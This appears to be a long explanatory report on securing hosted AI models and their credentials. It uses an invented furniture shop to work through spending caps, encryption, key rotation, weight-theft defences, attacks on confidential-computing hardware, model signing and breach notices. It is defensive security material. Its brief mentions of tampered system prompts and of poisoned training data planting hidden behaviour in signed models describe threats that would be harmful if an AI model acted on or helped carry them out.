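Some vendors offer similar write-only storage. Customers of Vercel, a platform that hosts websites and applications, can mark an environment variable as "sensitive" so that no one can read its value back. In an incident that Vercel (2026) disclosed in April, an intruder took over an employee's account and decrypted variables that customers had not marked this way. The setting offers less protection against an intruder inside the customer's running program, because the program still needs the value.

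### Credentials that expire

A stolen API key usually works until someone cancels it. Workload identity federation replaces it with a short-lived credential that a program gets by proving its identity. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes an exchange with four steps:

1. The cloud platform that runs Pellam's program gives it a signed token stating which program it is.
2. The program sends this token to Anthropic.
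3. Anthropic checks the signature and compares the token's details with a rule that Pellam set up in advance.
4. If they match, Anthropic returns an access token for one service account.

The access token lasts an hour by default, and customers can choose anything from one minute to 24 hours. It can't last more than twice the time left on the identity token, except that the minimum is always one minute.

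In the first case that Wiz traced, heavy use began four days after the theft, by which time a one-hour token would have expired. But the thief first tested the key within 30 minutes, when such a token might still have worked. At the rate of charges in the Mexican case, a thief who used a new token immediately could run up about $1,700 in an hour.

Short lifetimes don't help much against an intruder who controls Pellam's program, because the intruder can keep requesting new tokens. Anthropic also warns that the method is only as strong as the system that signs the identity tokens. Mistakes in the rules are another risk. When an intruder broke into the hosting platform Railway in October 2026, a misconfigured link between identities and permissions helped them reach a machine that could decrypt customers' variables, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen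 AI keys*.

OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes much the same exchange and adds an option for programs to identify themselves with a certificate. Such a program presents a certificate both when it gets the token and when it uses it, which should make a copied token harder to exploit. OpenRouter offers the feature only on its Business and Enterprise plans, according to its *Workload identity federation*. Pellam's order database may not accept such tokens, in which case Pellam still needs an ordinary password for it.

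Pellam also has to remove its old key. If Anthropic's software finds both an API key and a federated identity, it uses the key, so Pellam could complete the set-up and keep using the permanent key without noticing. Anthropic tells customers to remove the key from every place that supplies it, confirm that the program is using the federated identity, and then delete the key.

### Narrow permissions and spending caps

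In 2025, an employee of xAI published an API key in a code repository. The security company GitGuardian found that the key gave access to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models, some apparently trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025). GitGuardian alerted the employee on March 2, but the key still worked on April 30. A key limited to one model would have exposed far less.

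Pellam's fallback key only needs permission to send messages to one model, not to list other models or create keys. The first key that Wiz traced had much wider permissions. Read and McCarthy report that the thief tried models from several developers and that every call worked except those to Claude Fable 5.1. About three quarters of the successful calls during the later surge went to Claude's Opus models. If the key had covered only a small, cheap model, the thief would have had less to sell.

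The second key had restrictions, but it was still used for more than a million calls. Permissions limit which actions a thief can take, so Pellam needs a separate limit on how much the key can be used.

Short-lived tokens don't automatically have narrower permissions. By default, Anthropic's tokens give the same access as an ordinary workspace key, while OpenAI lets customers attach a smaller set of permissions to each identity rule. The systems that receive a credential also have to enforce its limits. iTnews reports that the intruder at Railway first stole a credential meant only for build tasks, but an internal workflow system accepted it too.

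A spending cap stops a key or account from working once its charges reach a set amount. Suppose Pellam's fallback model normally costs $6 a day and Pellam sets a daily cap of $50. A thief spending $1,700 an hour would reach it in under two minutes. The loss over 12 hours would fall from about $20,500 to $50, or $100 if the theft ran past midnight. A thief who stayed just below the cap could still take about $2,500 over eight weeks, so Pellam still needs to check its usage.

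The provider that issued the key has to enforce the cap, because a thief can call the provider directly and bypass any limit in Pellam's own program. The cap also stops Pellam's legitimate requests once the thief has used up the allowance, but for a fallback model that is probably better than an unlimited bill.

A spending alert is much weaker than a cap. In one case Google described, a thief cost the victim nearly $1 million in under eight hours, so an alert that staff read the next morning would have been too late. Help Net Security reports that thieves also test keys with requests too small to trigger alerts. According to the same report, Mandiant advises companies to watch for changes to their AI accounts and services as well, because some intruders switched on services the victim had left off.

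### Conditions on a vendor's access

If a vendor needs to work inside Pellam's cloud account, Pellam can set conditions on when its cloud accepts the vendor's identity. Qubole's customers had followed the recommended set-up, but an attacker who had Qubole's credentials and the customers' codes still got in.

With that set-up, the customer typically trusts the vendor's whole AWS account. In an example from Morrow and colleagues, an attacker used two identities from Qubole's account. One also handled Qubole's ordinary traffic, while Morrow and colleagues saw the other only in the attack. A customer that trusted only the ordinary identity could have blocked the other, but the attacker might have switched to the ordinary one. Requiring requests to come from Qubole's usual network would have stopped both, unless the attacker also got into that network.

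Most of the roles the attacker entered were idle. Pellam could disable any vendor role that goes unused for 30 days and restore it if a job fails.

Anthropic describes similar conditions for a beta feature that lets Claude connect to customers' cloud systems. It tells administrators to check that each token belongs to their own organisation, which keeps out agents working for other customers. In one version for Google's cloud, Anthropic also advises against giving Claude's identity any permission to create credentials, because Claude could then obtain one that works outside the controlled connection. An intruder who took over Claude's connection could use such a credential even after Pellam had closed that connection.

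### Envelope encryption with a customer-managed key

Envelope encryption uses one key to encrypt the data and a second key to encrypt the first. With a customer-managed key, the customer controls the second key, usually through a cloud company's key service. Fireworks offers customer-managed keys for training data, and AWS offers them for models that customers fine-tune on Bedrock.

Suppose Pellam uploads a file of support chats, *m*:

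1. The vendor creates a random data key, *k*, and uses it to encrypt the file. The result is E(*k*, *m*).
2. The vendor sends *k* to the key service, which encrypts it with Pellam's master key, *K*. The result is E(*K*, *k*), often called the wrapped key. The master key never leaves the service.
3. The vendor stores the encrypted file and the wrapped key together, and erases the readable copy of *k*.
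4. When a training job needs the file, the vendor sends the wrapped key back to the key service. The service checks that Pellam still allows this, logs the request and returns *k*.
5. The vendor decrypts the file in memory, runs the job and erases *k* again.

Using two keys saves work when Pellam changes its master key. The service only has to wrap the data key again, typically just 32 bytes, instead of re-encrypting the whole file, which could be a terabyte of model weights.

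A thief who takes a disk or backup gets the encrypted file and the wrapped key, but neither is readable without the master key. If Pellam leaves the vendor or suspects a break-in, it can disable the master key. The vendor then can't open the stored data, although a job that already has the data key may continue until it finishes. Disabling the master key also stops Pellam's own jobs, and if Pellam destroys that key, nobody can recover the data.

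Encryption at rest fails against an attacker who acts through the running service. The attacker makes the service request the data key as if for a normal job. The request comes from an identity that Pellam allows, so the key service returns the key. Intruders also got past encryption at rest through SonicWall's download service and CircleCI's running programs.

In a recent breach at Railway, an intruder reached a database of encrypted customer variables along with the means to decrypt them, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000 in fraudulent AI charges*. Railway estimates that this could have exposed variables from up to 100,000 workspaces. The intruder searched for variable names that matched AI providers' keys. If the variables had been encrypted with customer-managed keys that Railway's service could use, the intruder could probably still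 have decrypted them. Customers would have had a log of decryption requests and a way to cut off further access, but an attacker as fast as the one in the Qubole case could have finished before anyone reacted.

Vendors can truthfully say that they encrypt customers' data even when an intruder can still read it. IT Brew's *Vercel breach indicates larger issue of outdated security* (2026) reports that Vercel's chief executive said the company stored its customers' variables "fully encrypted at rest". The intruder still read some of them through Vercel's own systems.

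### Encryption on the customer's side

Pellam can stop that kind of attacker by encrypting a file before uploading it and never giving the vendor the key. Someone who takes over the vendor's service can then copy only the encrypted version. But the vendor can't use the file either. It can't train a model on encrypted chats or call Pellam's order database with a password it can't read.

| | Vendor-held key | Customer-managed key | Encryption on the customer's side |
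|---|---|---|---|
| Stops theft of a disk or backup? | Yes, if the thief doesn't also get the key | Yes | Yes |
| Stops an intruder in the running service? | No | Not until Pellam withdraws the key | Yes |
| Lets the vendor use the data? | Yes | Yes, while Pellam allows it | No |

This method suits data that Pellam stores but doesn't currently need the platform to use, such as old chats, finished training data and backups of its settings. Pellam could delete chats from the live system after 30 days and keep an encrypted archive for investigations. It would have to store the archive's long random key somewhere else. Confidential computing is the nearest equivalent for data in use, such as the current system prompt.

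### Catching unwanted changes

To detect harmful edits made from an authorised account, Pellam needs an approved copy of its prompts and policies outside the console, because it can't detect these edits through encryption.

Version control, which software teams already use for code, keeps every earlier version of a file and records who made each change and when. Pellam can keep its prompts and policies, including the refund rule, under version control and require a second person to approve each change. This would make it harder for one insider, or someone with one stolen login, to make a harmful change.

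The approval rule works only if nobody can bypass it. Someone changed Grok's prompt even though xAI had a review process. Techzine's *CodeBreach enables takeover of AWS GitHub repositories* describes how researchers at Wiz exploited a faulty filter in AWS's build service to get administrator rights over the code for a widely used AWS toolkit, which meant they could approve changes themselves. Criminals have used stolen administrator tokens to remove the protections on code and force in malicious changes, according to Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* (2026). Pellam should therefore keep administrator rights away from automated accounts and alert both developers if anyone turns off the approval rule.

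After approval, a release system can sign the prompt files with a private key, as in model signing. Pellam's program then rejects any file altered after signing. A signature doesn't show whether the approved prompt was sensible. It also protects a prompt stored in the vendor's console only if the vendor's platform checks signatures, which is one reason to keep the prompt in Pellam's own code.

Release systems often contain their own keys. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for GitHub Actions* explains how an automated GitHub job can call OpenAI's models without storing a long-lived key on GitHub. Pellam could use this method to test a new prompt before release.

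For anything that stays in the console, a program can download the live settings every hour and compare them with the approved copy. The altered refund instruction described earlier cost shoppers about $6,000 a week, or $48,000 over eight weeks. An hourly comparison would have limited the loss to about $36 if Pellam had fixed the line immediately. The program should run outside the vendor's platform and have read-only access. But an intruder who controls the vendor's system could return the approved prompt to the program while using a different one for shoppers. Pellam can reduce that risk by asking the live assistant a few test questions about refunds.

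Pellam also needs logs in an account that the vendor can't change, because an intruder may delete those on the platform. Logs of who read a secret matter as much as logs of who changed it. Vercel found a few more affected accounts after it extended its investigation to records of environment variable reads. Copying every chat into a second store would undo the benefit of deleting chats, so for each one Pellam could log only the time, an ID and the fingerprint of the prompt that the assistant used.

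### Replacing Pellam's keys after a break-in

Suppose the vendor tells Pellam that an intruder has read environment variables. Pellam first stops putting new secrets in the console, since the intruder may still be there, and cuts the vendor's connections to its systems. It then disables its keys in this order:

| Order | Key | Why it comes here | What stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Console and release-system keys | A thief could use them to read or create replacement keys | New releases |
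| 2 | Order-database key | Pellam can't get stolen addresses back | Order lookups |
| 3 | Fallback model key | A thief could spend $1,700 an hour | Nothing, while the main model works |
| 4 | Ticketing key | Tickets contain complaints and contact details | Handing chats over to staff |
| 5 | Keys for test systems | They should reach only invented data | Tests |

A developer working alone disables the database before the model key because a thief might download every shopper's address in ten minutes, while leaving the model key active for that long costs less than $300 in model charges. If both developers are available, they can disable the two at the same time.

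For each key, Pellam disables the old key at the service that issued it and creates a new one. It then updates every program that uses the key, restarts or redeploys those programs, and tests them. Railway recommended much the same sequence for AWS keys after its own breach, according to menow.fr's *Railway : vos clés AWS et Google Cloud nécessitent aussi des vérifications*. The key may also be on a developer's laptop or in an automated test, which will fail if Pellam forgets to update it. In a routine rotation, Pellam can avoid an interruption by creating and testing the new key before disabling the old one. After a theft, it is usually better to disable the old key first and accept a short interruption, because the thief can use the key until it is disabled.

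Disabling a key may not end access immediately. On Google's cloud, a thief who has already exchanged the key for a short-lived token may be able to use that token for up to an hour. Pellam can disable the whole service account to end access sooner, but this also stops any legitimate program that uses the account.

Pellam should replace all the keys it stored on the platform, even if the vendor lists only some as exposed. Trunk, a software company that used Vercel, did this after the April break-in, including the variables it had marked as sensitive, according to Trunk's *Vercel April 2026 Security Incident* (2026). Pellam should then check its logs for accounts, permissions and running machines that a thief may have created, because these remain after the old keys stop working. menow.fr adds that an unfamiliar network address is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an intrusion.

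Deleting a key from the console doesn't cancel it. The console has only a copy, so a thief can still use the key until it is cancelled with the database or model provider that issued it. Notion gave its customers the same warning about passwords and keys in leaked chats, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack* (2026). Vercel likewise told customers to replace their secrets before deleting projects or accounts. Pellam should delete the console's copies last, because until then they serve as a list of what to replace. If Pellam deletes a stolen key from the console but never cancels it, someone may use it much later. Wiz found that attackers reused access tokens several weeks after they were stolen in May 2026, and believes these attackers were from different groups than the original thieves.

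## Which measures protect stored weights, and against whom?

Nobody can cancel a stolen copy of a model the way Pellam can cancel a stolen key, so protecting weights means stopping a thief before the copy is complete. A measure that stops a criminal gang may barely slow down an intelligence agency. Much of the discussion now uses RAND's 2024 scale, which matches sets of measures to classes of attacker.

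### Five levels of protection

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national-security officials and senior security staff at leading AI companies. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, called attack vectors, in nine categories. Many are familiar, such as cracking passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others involve bribing an employee, getting a spy hired, picking up signals that leak from a machine's electronics, or breaking in with weapons. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods, though not necessarily to steal AI models.

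RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and abilities. It asked experts how likely each class was to succeed with each method in a single operation against an average technology company. Eight of the methods looked infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. A company that prepares only for criminals may not have considered these eight. The experts mostly agreed about weaker attackers but disagreed far more about states, many of whose operations never become public.

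Each security level describes the protection a company needs against one class of attacker, and includes everything in the levels below it:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights, a log of who opened them, a second login check |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers, keys in a key management system, security tests by outsiders |
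| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make copying hard, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for storage, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

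Extra layers help only if they are independent. If an intruder gets past each layer one time in ten, two independent layers let through one attack in 100 and four let through one in 10,000. But if a single administrator's account can switch off all four, and an intruder can take over that account one time in 50, the intruder gets through at least one time in 50, however good each layer is.

RAND offers these levels as rough benchmarks and does not certify anyone, so a company's claim to be at SL3 is its own opinion. The levels cover only theft of the most advanced models, which take up terabytes. They were not designed for tampering, for weights that anyone can download, or for a small adapter like Pellam's. Even within that scope, some of the experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

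### Where developers say they stand

No leading developer publishes a tested security level. In *Security*, Thiergart (2025) gave a personal estimate in May that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, a few had perhaps started on SL4, and some were well behind. She knows the companies' security staff and co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works on the highest level. She also said researchers sometimes still kept weights on laptops, which SL2 forbids.

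Anthropic has published more detail than most AI companies. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) bases the protection a model needs on the model's abilities. When the company launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a standard called ASL-3, with more than 100 security controls. Anthropic said these were primarily meant to protect against "sophisticated non-state" attackers. That same month, it changed the standard to exclude protection against all sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. ASL-3 is therefore narrower than the similarly named SL3, which covers insiders in general.

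Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, it now recommends SL4 for the industry and protection against insiders, including the chief executive. In recommending SL4, Anthropic does not claim to have reached it.

Google DeepMind also uses the scale to set targets. In 2025, its Frontier Safety Framework recommended roughly SL2 for models with several kinds of dangerous ability and SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, sets its own "High" security standard, with limited access, layered defences and outside audits. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had started blocking outgoing connections unless staff approved them, and kept some technology on isolated computers. These accounts describe the companies' aims and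 some of their practices, but outsiders can't tell from them how well the measures work.

There seems to be no published outside assessment that places Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind at a particular security level. Published outside reviews have mostly dealt with other questions. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems that automate research, while the company's account of weight security is in an appendix. A separate METR (2026) review assessed an unredacted version of a report on sabotage by AI models. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, but it had not done so for the August report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

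In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts and officials what would most improve AI security. Better ways to audit companies and systems ranked seventh in importance. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for Irregular, which sells such audits. Even so, without audits customers have only the developers' own descriptions to rely on.

### Plans for SL5

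In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible with existing technology. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft focuses on work that takes years to prepare, such as constructing shielded buildings and persuading chip makers to add security features.

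Under this plan, the weights stay in small, isolated networks called weight enclaves, each within one building. Only tested and signed programs run there, and researchers can't experiment with code inside. Two authorised people must always be present in the surrounding secure area. The whole system has no internet connection.

An SL5 system of this kind could not answer Pellam's shoppers, because no outside customer could reach it. Thiergart and colleagues intend it for a developer that keeps its most capable model inside the company to do research. The large questions they leave open include whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether encrypted links between distant buildings can withstand attack by a state. The second question affects whether a developer can train one model across several sites. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*,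 proposes a national programme to do the work.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

A company that guards its main store well can still lose a model from a backup, a test server or an old checkpoint. RAND counts less secure extra copies as a separate attack vector, and at SL2 expects a company to prevent unapproved copies or search for them regularly. The "incomplete models" stolen from Fireworks may have been such copies. Anthropic planned to leave fake weights on its systems as bait, because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to open them. A company can only reduce the number of real copies so far, because a heavily used model runs on many machines at once.

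Reducing the number of people with access is more controversial. Some of the experts whom RAND interviewed said weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Requiring two people to approve each access is another way to reduce the same risk. Suppose each employee with access has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of becoming a thief or losing control of their account. The chance that the company has enough compromised employees for a theft in a given year is then:

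| Employees with access | One person can copy the weights | Copying needs two people |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.02% |

Limiting access to 20 people reduces the chance of unauthorized access about as much as requiring a second approval. Doing both reduces it to about one in 5,000. This estimate holds only if employees are compromised independently, but an intruder who controls the company's login system could take over two accounts as easily as one. The second approval also adds almost no protection if the approver accepts every request without reading it.

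Anthropic says two people must approve access to model weights. In 2024, it described plans to replace permanent access with temporary access, for which an employee would need a hardware login device, a stated reason and a colleague's approval.

A company can also split the decryption key between two employees, so that decrypting the weights requires both. It picks a random string of bits *a* as long as the key *k*, and calculates *b* = *k* ⊕ *a*, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. One employee holds *a* and the other holds *b*. Either string alone reveals nothing about the key, but *a* ⊕ *b* gives *k*. The weak point is the machine that combines the strings, because it briefly holds the whole key.

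Approval rules apply to people, but the programs that run a model read its weights without approval. In Unit 42's attack on Vertex AI, a malicious model copied other models in the same project through a service account that already had permission to read them, so requiring a second approver would not have stopped it.

### Interfaces and traffic limits

At SL3 and above, authorised staff use an interface that lets them run or test the model but makes it hard to copy the weights. RAND recommends keeping its code small and simple, since every extra function could contain a flaw. Pellam's shoppers already use such an interface, a chat window that returns only text.

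The protection disappears if the file is available some other way, as it was in the storage behind Google's Vertex AI console. Some work also requires direct access to the weights, including training and research into a model's internal workings. Thiergart and colleagues move this work into the weight enclave and let only the results out.

A traffic limit applies even when an intruder has bypassed the interface. As the earlier transfer times showed, a low enough limit can stretch the theft of a very large model over months. In 2025, Anthropic introduced limits it called "preliminary". Its systems can block a suspicious flow of data, and the company hopes eventually to set limits low enough that it would almost always catch a thief before the copy was complete. As part of this work, it also had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

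Software can enforce the limit, but an intruder with administrator rights may be able to switch it off. SL4 therefore puts the limit in hardware. Thiergart and colleagues treat a physical limit as the last defence if every alarm fails. It has to be low enough to delay a thief but high enough for legitimate answers, so they suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning before the answer leaves. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning for every 500 tokens of answer, removing the reasoning cuts outgoing text by about 91%, so the limit can be one-eleventh as high.

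The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether such limits are worthwhile. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others said they would fail and badly disrupt normal work. The answer probably depends on the company. A developer that runs one enormous model in its own buildings can predict its traffic far better than a platform where thousands of customers upload and download models of every size. With a cap, the developer also needs another way to move weights between sites. The SL5 plan uses encrypted disks, which then need guarding too.

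### Keys that stay in hardware

A company can keep the master key for its encrypted weights in a hardware security module, a device that uses keys internally and is built not to reveal them. But as with envelope encryption in general, the device uses the key for any program it accepts as authorised, and that program then decrypts the weights into ordinary memory.

A more ambitious device would keep the weights inside as well and return only answers. RAND recommends developing something like this for SL5, and experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked a tamper-proof module for weights eighth in importance. The device would need enough computing power to run a very large model, so it is much harder to build than one that stores keys.

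### Confidential computing step by step

Confidential computing keeps decrypted weights in a protected area of memory that even the machine's own administrators can't normally read. The details differ between products, but the sequence is broadly as follows:

1. **Measured start-up.** Before the protected area runs a piece of software, the hardware or trusted start-up code calculates its fingerprint. It adds each fingerprint to a running value, *M*, by calculating *M*ₙ = H(*M*ₙ₋₁, H(*c*ₙ)), where *c*ₙ is the next piece of software and H is the fingerprint function. Changing one piece, or the order in which they load, changes the final value.
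2. **Attestation.** The owner's key service sends a new random number. The processor returns a report containing *M*, the random number and a fresh public key, signed with a secret that the manufacturer can vouch for. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
3. **Release of the key.** The key service checks the signature and the random number, and compares *M* with the value the owner approved. If everything matches, it encrypts the key to the weights so that only the protected program can open it.
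4. **Decryption inside protected memory.** The program recovers the key, decrypts the weights and runs the model. When the main processor writes this data to its memory chips, it encrypts it, so other programs on the machine see only scrambled data.

Large models run mostly on specialised AI processors, which also need protection. These processors may have to provide their own report, and data must stay encrypted while moving between them and the main processor. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell processors still depend on the main processor for part of their protection. They want AI processors that can shut out the rest of the machine by themselves.

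The protection depends on who runs the key service. If Pellam's vendor runs both the service and the machine, it can approve any software it likes, including a program that copies the adapter. Pellam is much better protected if it controls the list of approved values itself or has an independent company do so. Whoever controls the list must then approve each software update before the vendor installs it, or Pellam's assistant will stop working.

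The value *M* identifies the software but doesn't show whether it is safe. A flawed program produces the same correct report every time. If the approved program opens model files that can contain code, an attacker could still use such a file to take control inside the protected area. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an intruder might combine several permitted operations to extract the weights.

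### Attacks on the protected hardware

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on this hardware: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, an attacker with access to a server puts a small device between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM used a device that cost about $50 to read and change protected data on an Intel system and to defeat AMD's attestation. WireTap worked on an older kind of memory and recovered a secret that Intel machines use to prove they are genuine. TEE.fail extended this to the newer memory in current servers for less than $1,000. It also showed that an attacker with a stolen secret could make AI work appear to run under Nvidia's protection when it did not.

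Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop attacks by someone with physical access. That is accurate, but the reply does not address the people who own and maintain the machines, who have that access. In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German security research centre, described StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors that can be exploited without an added device. Someone who controlled the server's main software could use it to interfere with a protected program. AMD released fixes for StackWarp, but a software update is unlikely to remove the weakness behind the physical attacks.

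Confidential computing protects Pellam's adapter against other tenants and most remote intruders, and makes it harder for a curious administrator to look at it. But Pellam can't use it to verify that the machine's owner is unable to look, because the owner, either the vendor or the cloud company behind it, can attach any device to the machine. A reputable cloud company would hardly risk its business for a furniture shop's adapter, so this gap is small for Pellam.

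The risk of physical tampering is larger for a developer with an unreleased model, because a state could bribe or pressure a technician. The developer needs guards, cameras and controls on what people bring into the building, as well as protected processors. A thief could also use a stolen attestation secret to make a machine in another country look genuine and request the key to the weights. The developer can reduce this risk by releasing keys only to machines it has recorded as being in guarded buildings.

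Before these attacks, the experts RAND interviewed agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the next step for protecting weights. It still ranked fourth in importance in the 2026 survey by Gekker and colleagues. That ranking is reasonable if confidential computing is meant to keep out remote intruders, who were behind the known break-ins at AI platforms.

### Signing a model

Unlike the measures so far, model signing lets a customer use digital fingerprints to check that a model is the one its developer approved. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a free tool for signing models, developed with Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer.

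The signing tool calculates a fingerprint of each file in the model's folder. The files should include the weights, the description of the architecture and the table that matches numbers to word-pieces, because changing any of them can change the model's answers. The tool puts the file names and fingerprints into one list, which the publisher signs. The publisher can sign with a long-lived private key, or with a short-lived certificate tied to a company login. The second method adds an entry to a public log, where the publisher can notice if someone else signs a model in its name.

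Before loading the model, a program recalculates the fingerprints, compares them with the list and checks the signature. At one gigabyte a second, this takes about a tenth of a second for Pellam's adapter and 17 minutes for a one-terabyte model, although several processors can share the work. The program also has to check that the signature comes from the expected signer, because a stranger who registers a publisher's abandoned name on Hugging Face can produce a valid signature for a malicious model.

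The check should cover the exact copy that goes into memory. In the Vertex AI upload attack, the swap happened after the upload, so a check on Pellam's own computer would have been too early. An attacker might also restore an older version with a genuine signature and a known flaw, so the program needs to check the version number too. For an adapter, Pellam should sign a list that includes the base model's fingerprint, because the adapter and base model together determine how the assistant behaves.

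A signature proves where the file came from, but not that the model behaves well. If an attacker has slipped poisoned documents into the training data, an honest developer may sign a model with a hidden behaviour, and the signature will still be valid. Signing also can't detect changes an intruder makes in memory after the signature check, as in the Eclypsium demonstration.

Hosting platforms often convert a model to a smaller number format so that it runs faster, and the converted file's fingerprint no longer matches the developer's original. The vendor can sign the converted file, but customers then have to trust the conversion. If the platform also uses confidential computing, it could include the fingerprint of the loaded weights in the attestation report. Pellam could then check from outside which version was answering its shoppers.

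### What each kind of hosted model needs

A developer with an unreleased model needs nearly all these measures, because it has the most to lose and a state may try to steal the model. Ordinary customers can't carry out many of them. Only a large developer, or the cloud company that hosts it, can redesign a data centre around hardware traffic limits, influence the design of future chips or vet everyone who enters the building. A developer that rents machines has to require some of these measures in its contract with the cloud company. If it uploads the model to an ordinary hosting platform instead, it may get little more protection than Pellam does.

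Pellam's adapter mainly needs protection for the personal details it may contain, and published weights need it only against tampering.

| Measure | Unreleased model | Pellam's adapter | Published weights | What Pellam can get from a platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer stored copies | Strong protection | Useful | No use against copying | It can delete old versions and checkpoints |
| Approval by two people | Strong protection | Useful | Useful for changes | It can require this for its own releases, but not for the vendor's staff |
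| Interface that returns only answers | Essential | Useful | Not needed for secrecy | Usually available, if no account can download the file |
| Limit on outgoing traffic | Strong protection if the model is huge | Almost no use | Not needed | Not available in a useful form |
| Key held in hardware | Useful, with limits | Useful, with limits | Not needed | Customer-managed keys on some platforms |
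| Confidential computing | Strong against remote intruders | Strong against remote intruders | Helps prevent changes while the model runs | From a few specialist hosts, or on rented machines |
| Model signing | Essential against tampering | Useful | Essential | It can sign its files, but the vendor has to check them at loading |

Large cloud companies already rent machines with protected AI processors. Pellam could run an open-weight model and its adapter on one of these and control the key itself, but it would then have to maintain the server, which it wanted to avoid by using a hosting platform. Most shops would probably do better to remove personal details from the chats before training, so that a stolen adapter contains little worth protecting.

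On an ordinary platform, Pellam can still limit download rights to one account. It can also keep a signed copy of the adapter outside the platform to compare against and restore from after a break-in.

Because the base model's weights are public, Pellam can roughly check that too. It can run the published version on a rented machine for an hour, send the same 200 questions to that version and the vendor's copy with random variation switched off, and compare the answers. Small differences may result from the vendor's conversion. If the two give very different answers about refunds, Pellam should ask the vendor which file it is running.

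## What must vendors tell customers, and who bears the loss?

Pellam would probably learn of a break-in from its vendor, which holds most of the logs. To respond, Pellam would need to know which of its keys, chats or models the intruder reached. Customers of SonicWall and Fireworks waited weeks for that information. Most legal deadlines for such notices depend on whether personal data was involved, and standard contracts leave customers to bear much of the cost of a break-in.

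### How long customers waited

| Notice | Vendor noticed | First version | Later version | Days between versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SonicWall to customers | Early September 2025 | September 17: fewer than 5% of firewalls | October 8: every backup customer | 21 |
| Fireworks to the public | October 6, 2026 | October 9: no evidence of access to models or datasets | November 9: datasets and incomplete models from some accounts | 31 |
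| Fireworks to Notion | October 6 or 24, 2026 | November 2: a small set of data, which proved to be test material | November 6: possibly customer data; November 8: final dataset confirmed | 6 |

The last row follows the timeline in Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). Fireworks took 15 days from noticing the intruder to confirming the dataset if the second break-in exposed Notion's data, or 33 days if the first did. SonicWall never disclosed when the thefts began, so outsiders can't calculate its full delay.

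Mixpanel, a company that analyses how people use websites, had a security incident that began on November 9, 2025. OpenAI, a customer, received the affected dataset 16 days later, on November 25, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Warns of Mixpanel Data Breach Impacting API Users*. OpenAI told its own users the next day.

Most of the delay can come after the vendor has told its customer. Fireworks told Uber about the misuse of its credentials two days after the theft of drivers' data. Gil reports in *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup* that four days later, Uber established that the thieves had reached drivers' personal information. Uber's notice to California's attorney general is dated 28 days after that, on November 10.

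### Why first notices understate the damage

Early in an investigation, "no evidence" often means that investigators haven't looked everywhere yet. Suppose an intruder copied 100 datasets, five of which contain customer data, and investigators have opened ten at random. There is a 58% chance that none of the ten contains customer data. If none does, the vendor could truthfully report that it had found no customer data in the datasets it had checked.

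The intruder may also come back. Fireworks published its first bulletin two weeks before the second break-in, and according to 杨, the company still had not ruled out a wider impact in November. Vercel did not close its April 2026 incident until October 16. Vendors also have a commercial reason to prefer a low estimate of the impact, and others can keep repeating that estimate after it is corrected. *Marquis Ransomware Attack Spurs Litigation Against SonicWall, Class Actions*, in Today's General Counsel, still gave a figure of about 5% at least four months after SonicWall withdrew it.

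A vendor may be wrong about what it stores. Fireworks had promised by contract not to keep any data, but Notion found that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used" (Cornelißen, 2026, *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*). Notion may have used a service that Fireworks' no-storage default didn't cover, though Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026) found no explanation in Notion's notice of why the data was kept. A customer who relied on the contract would have wrongly ruled out a leak of its chats.

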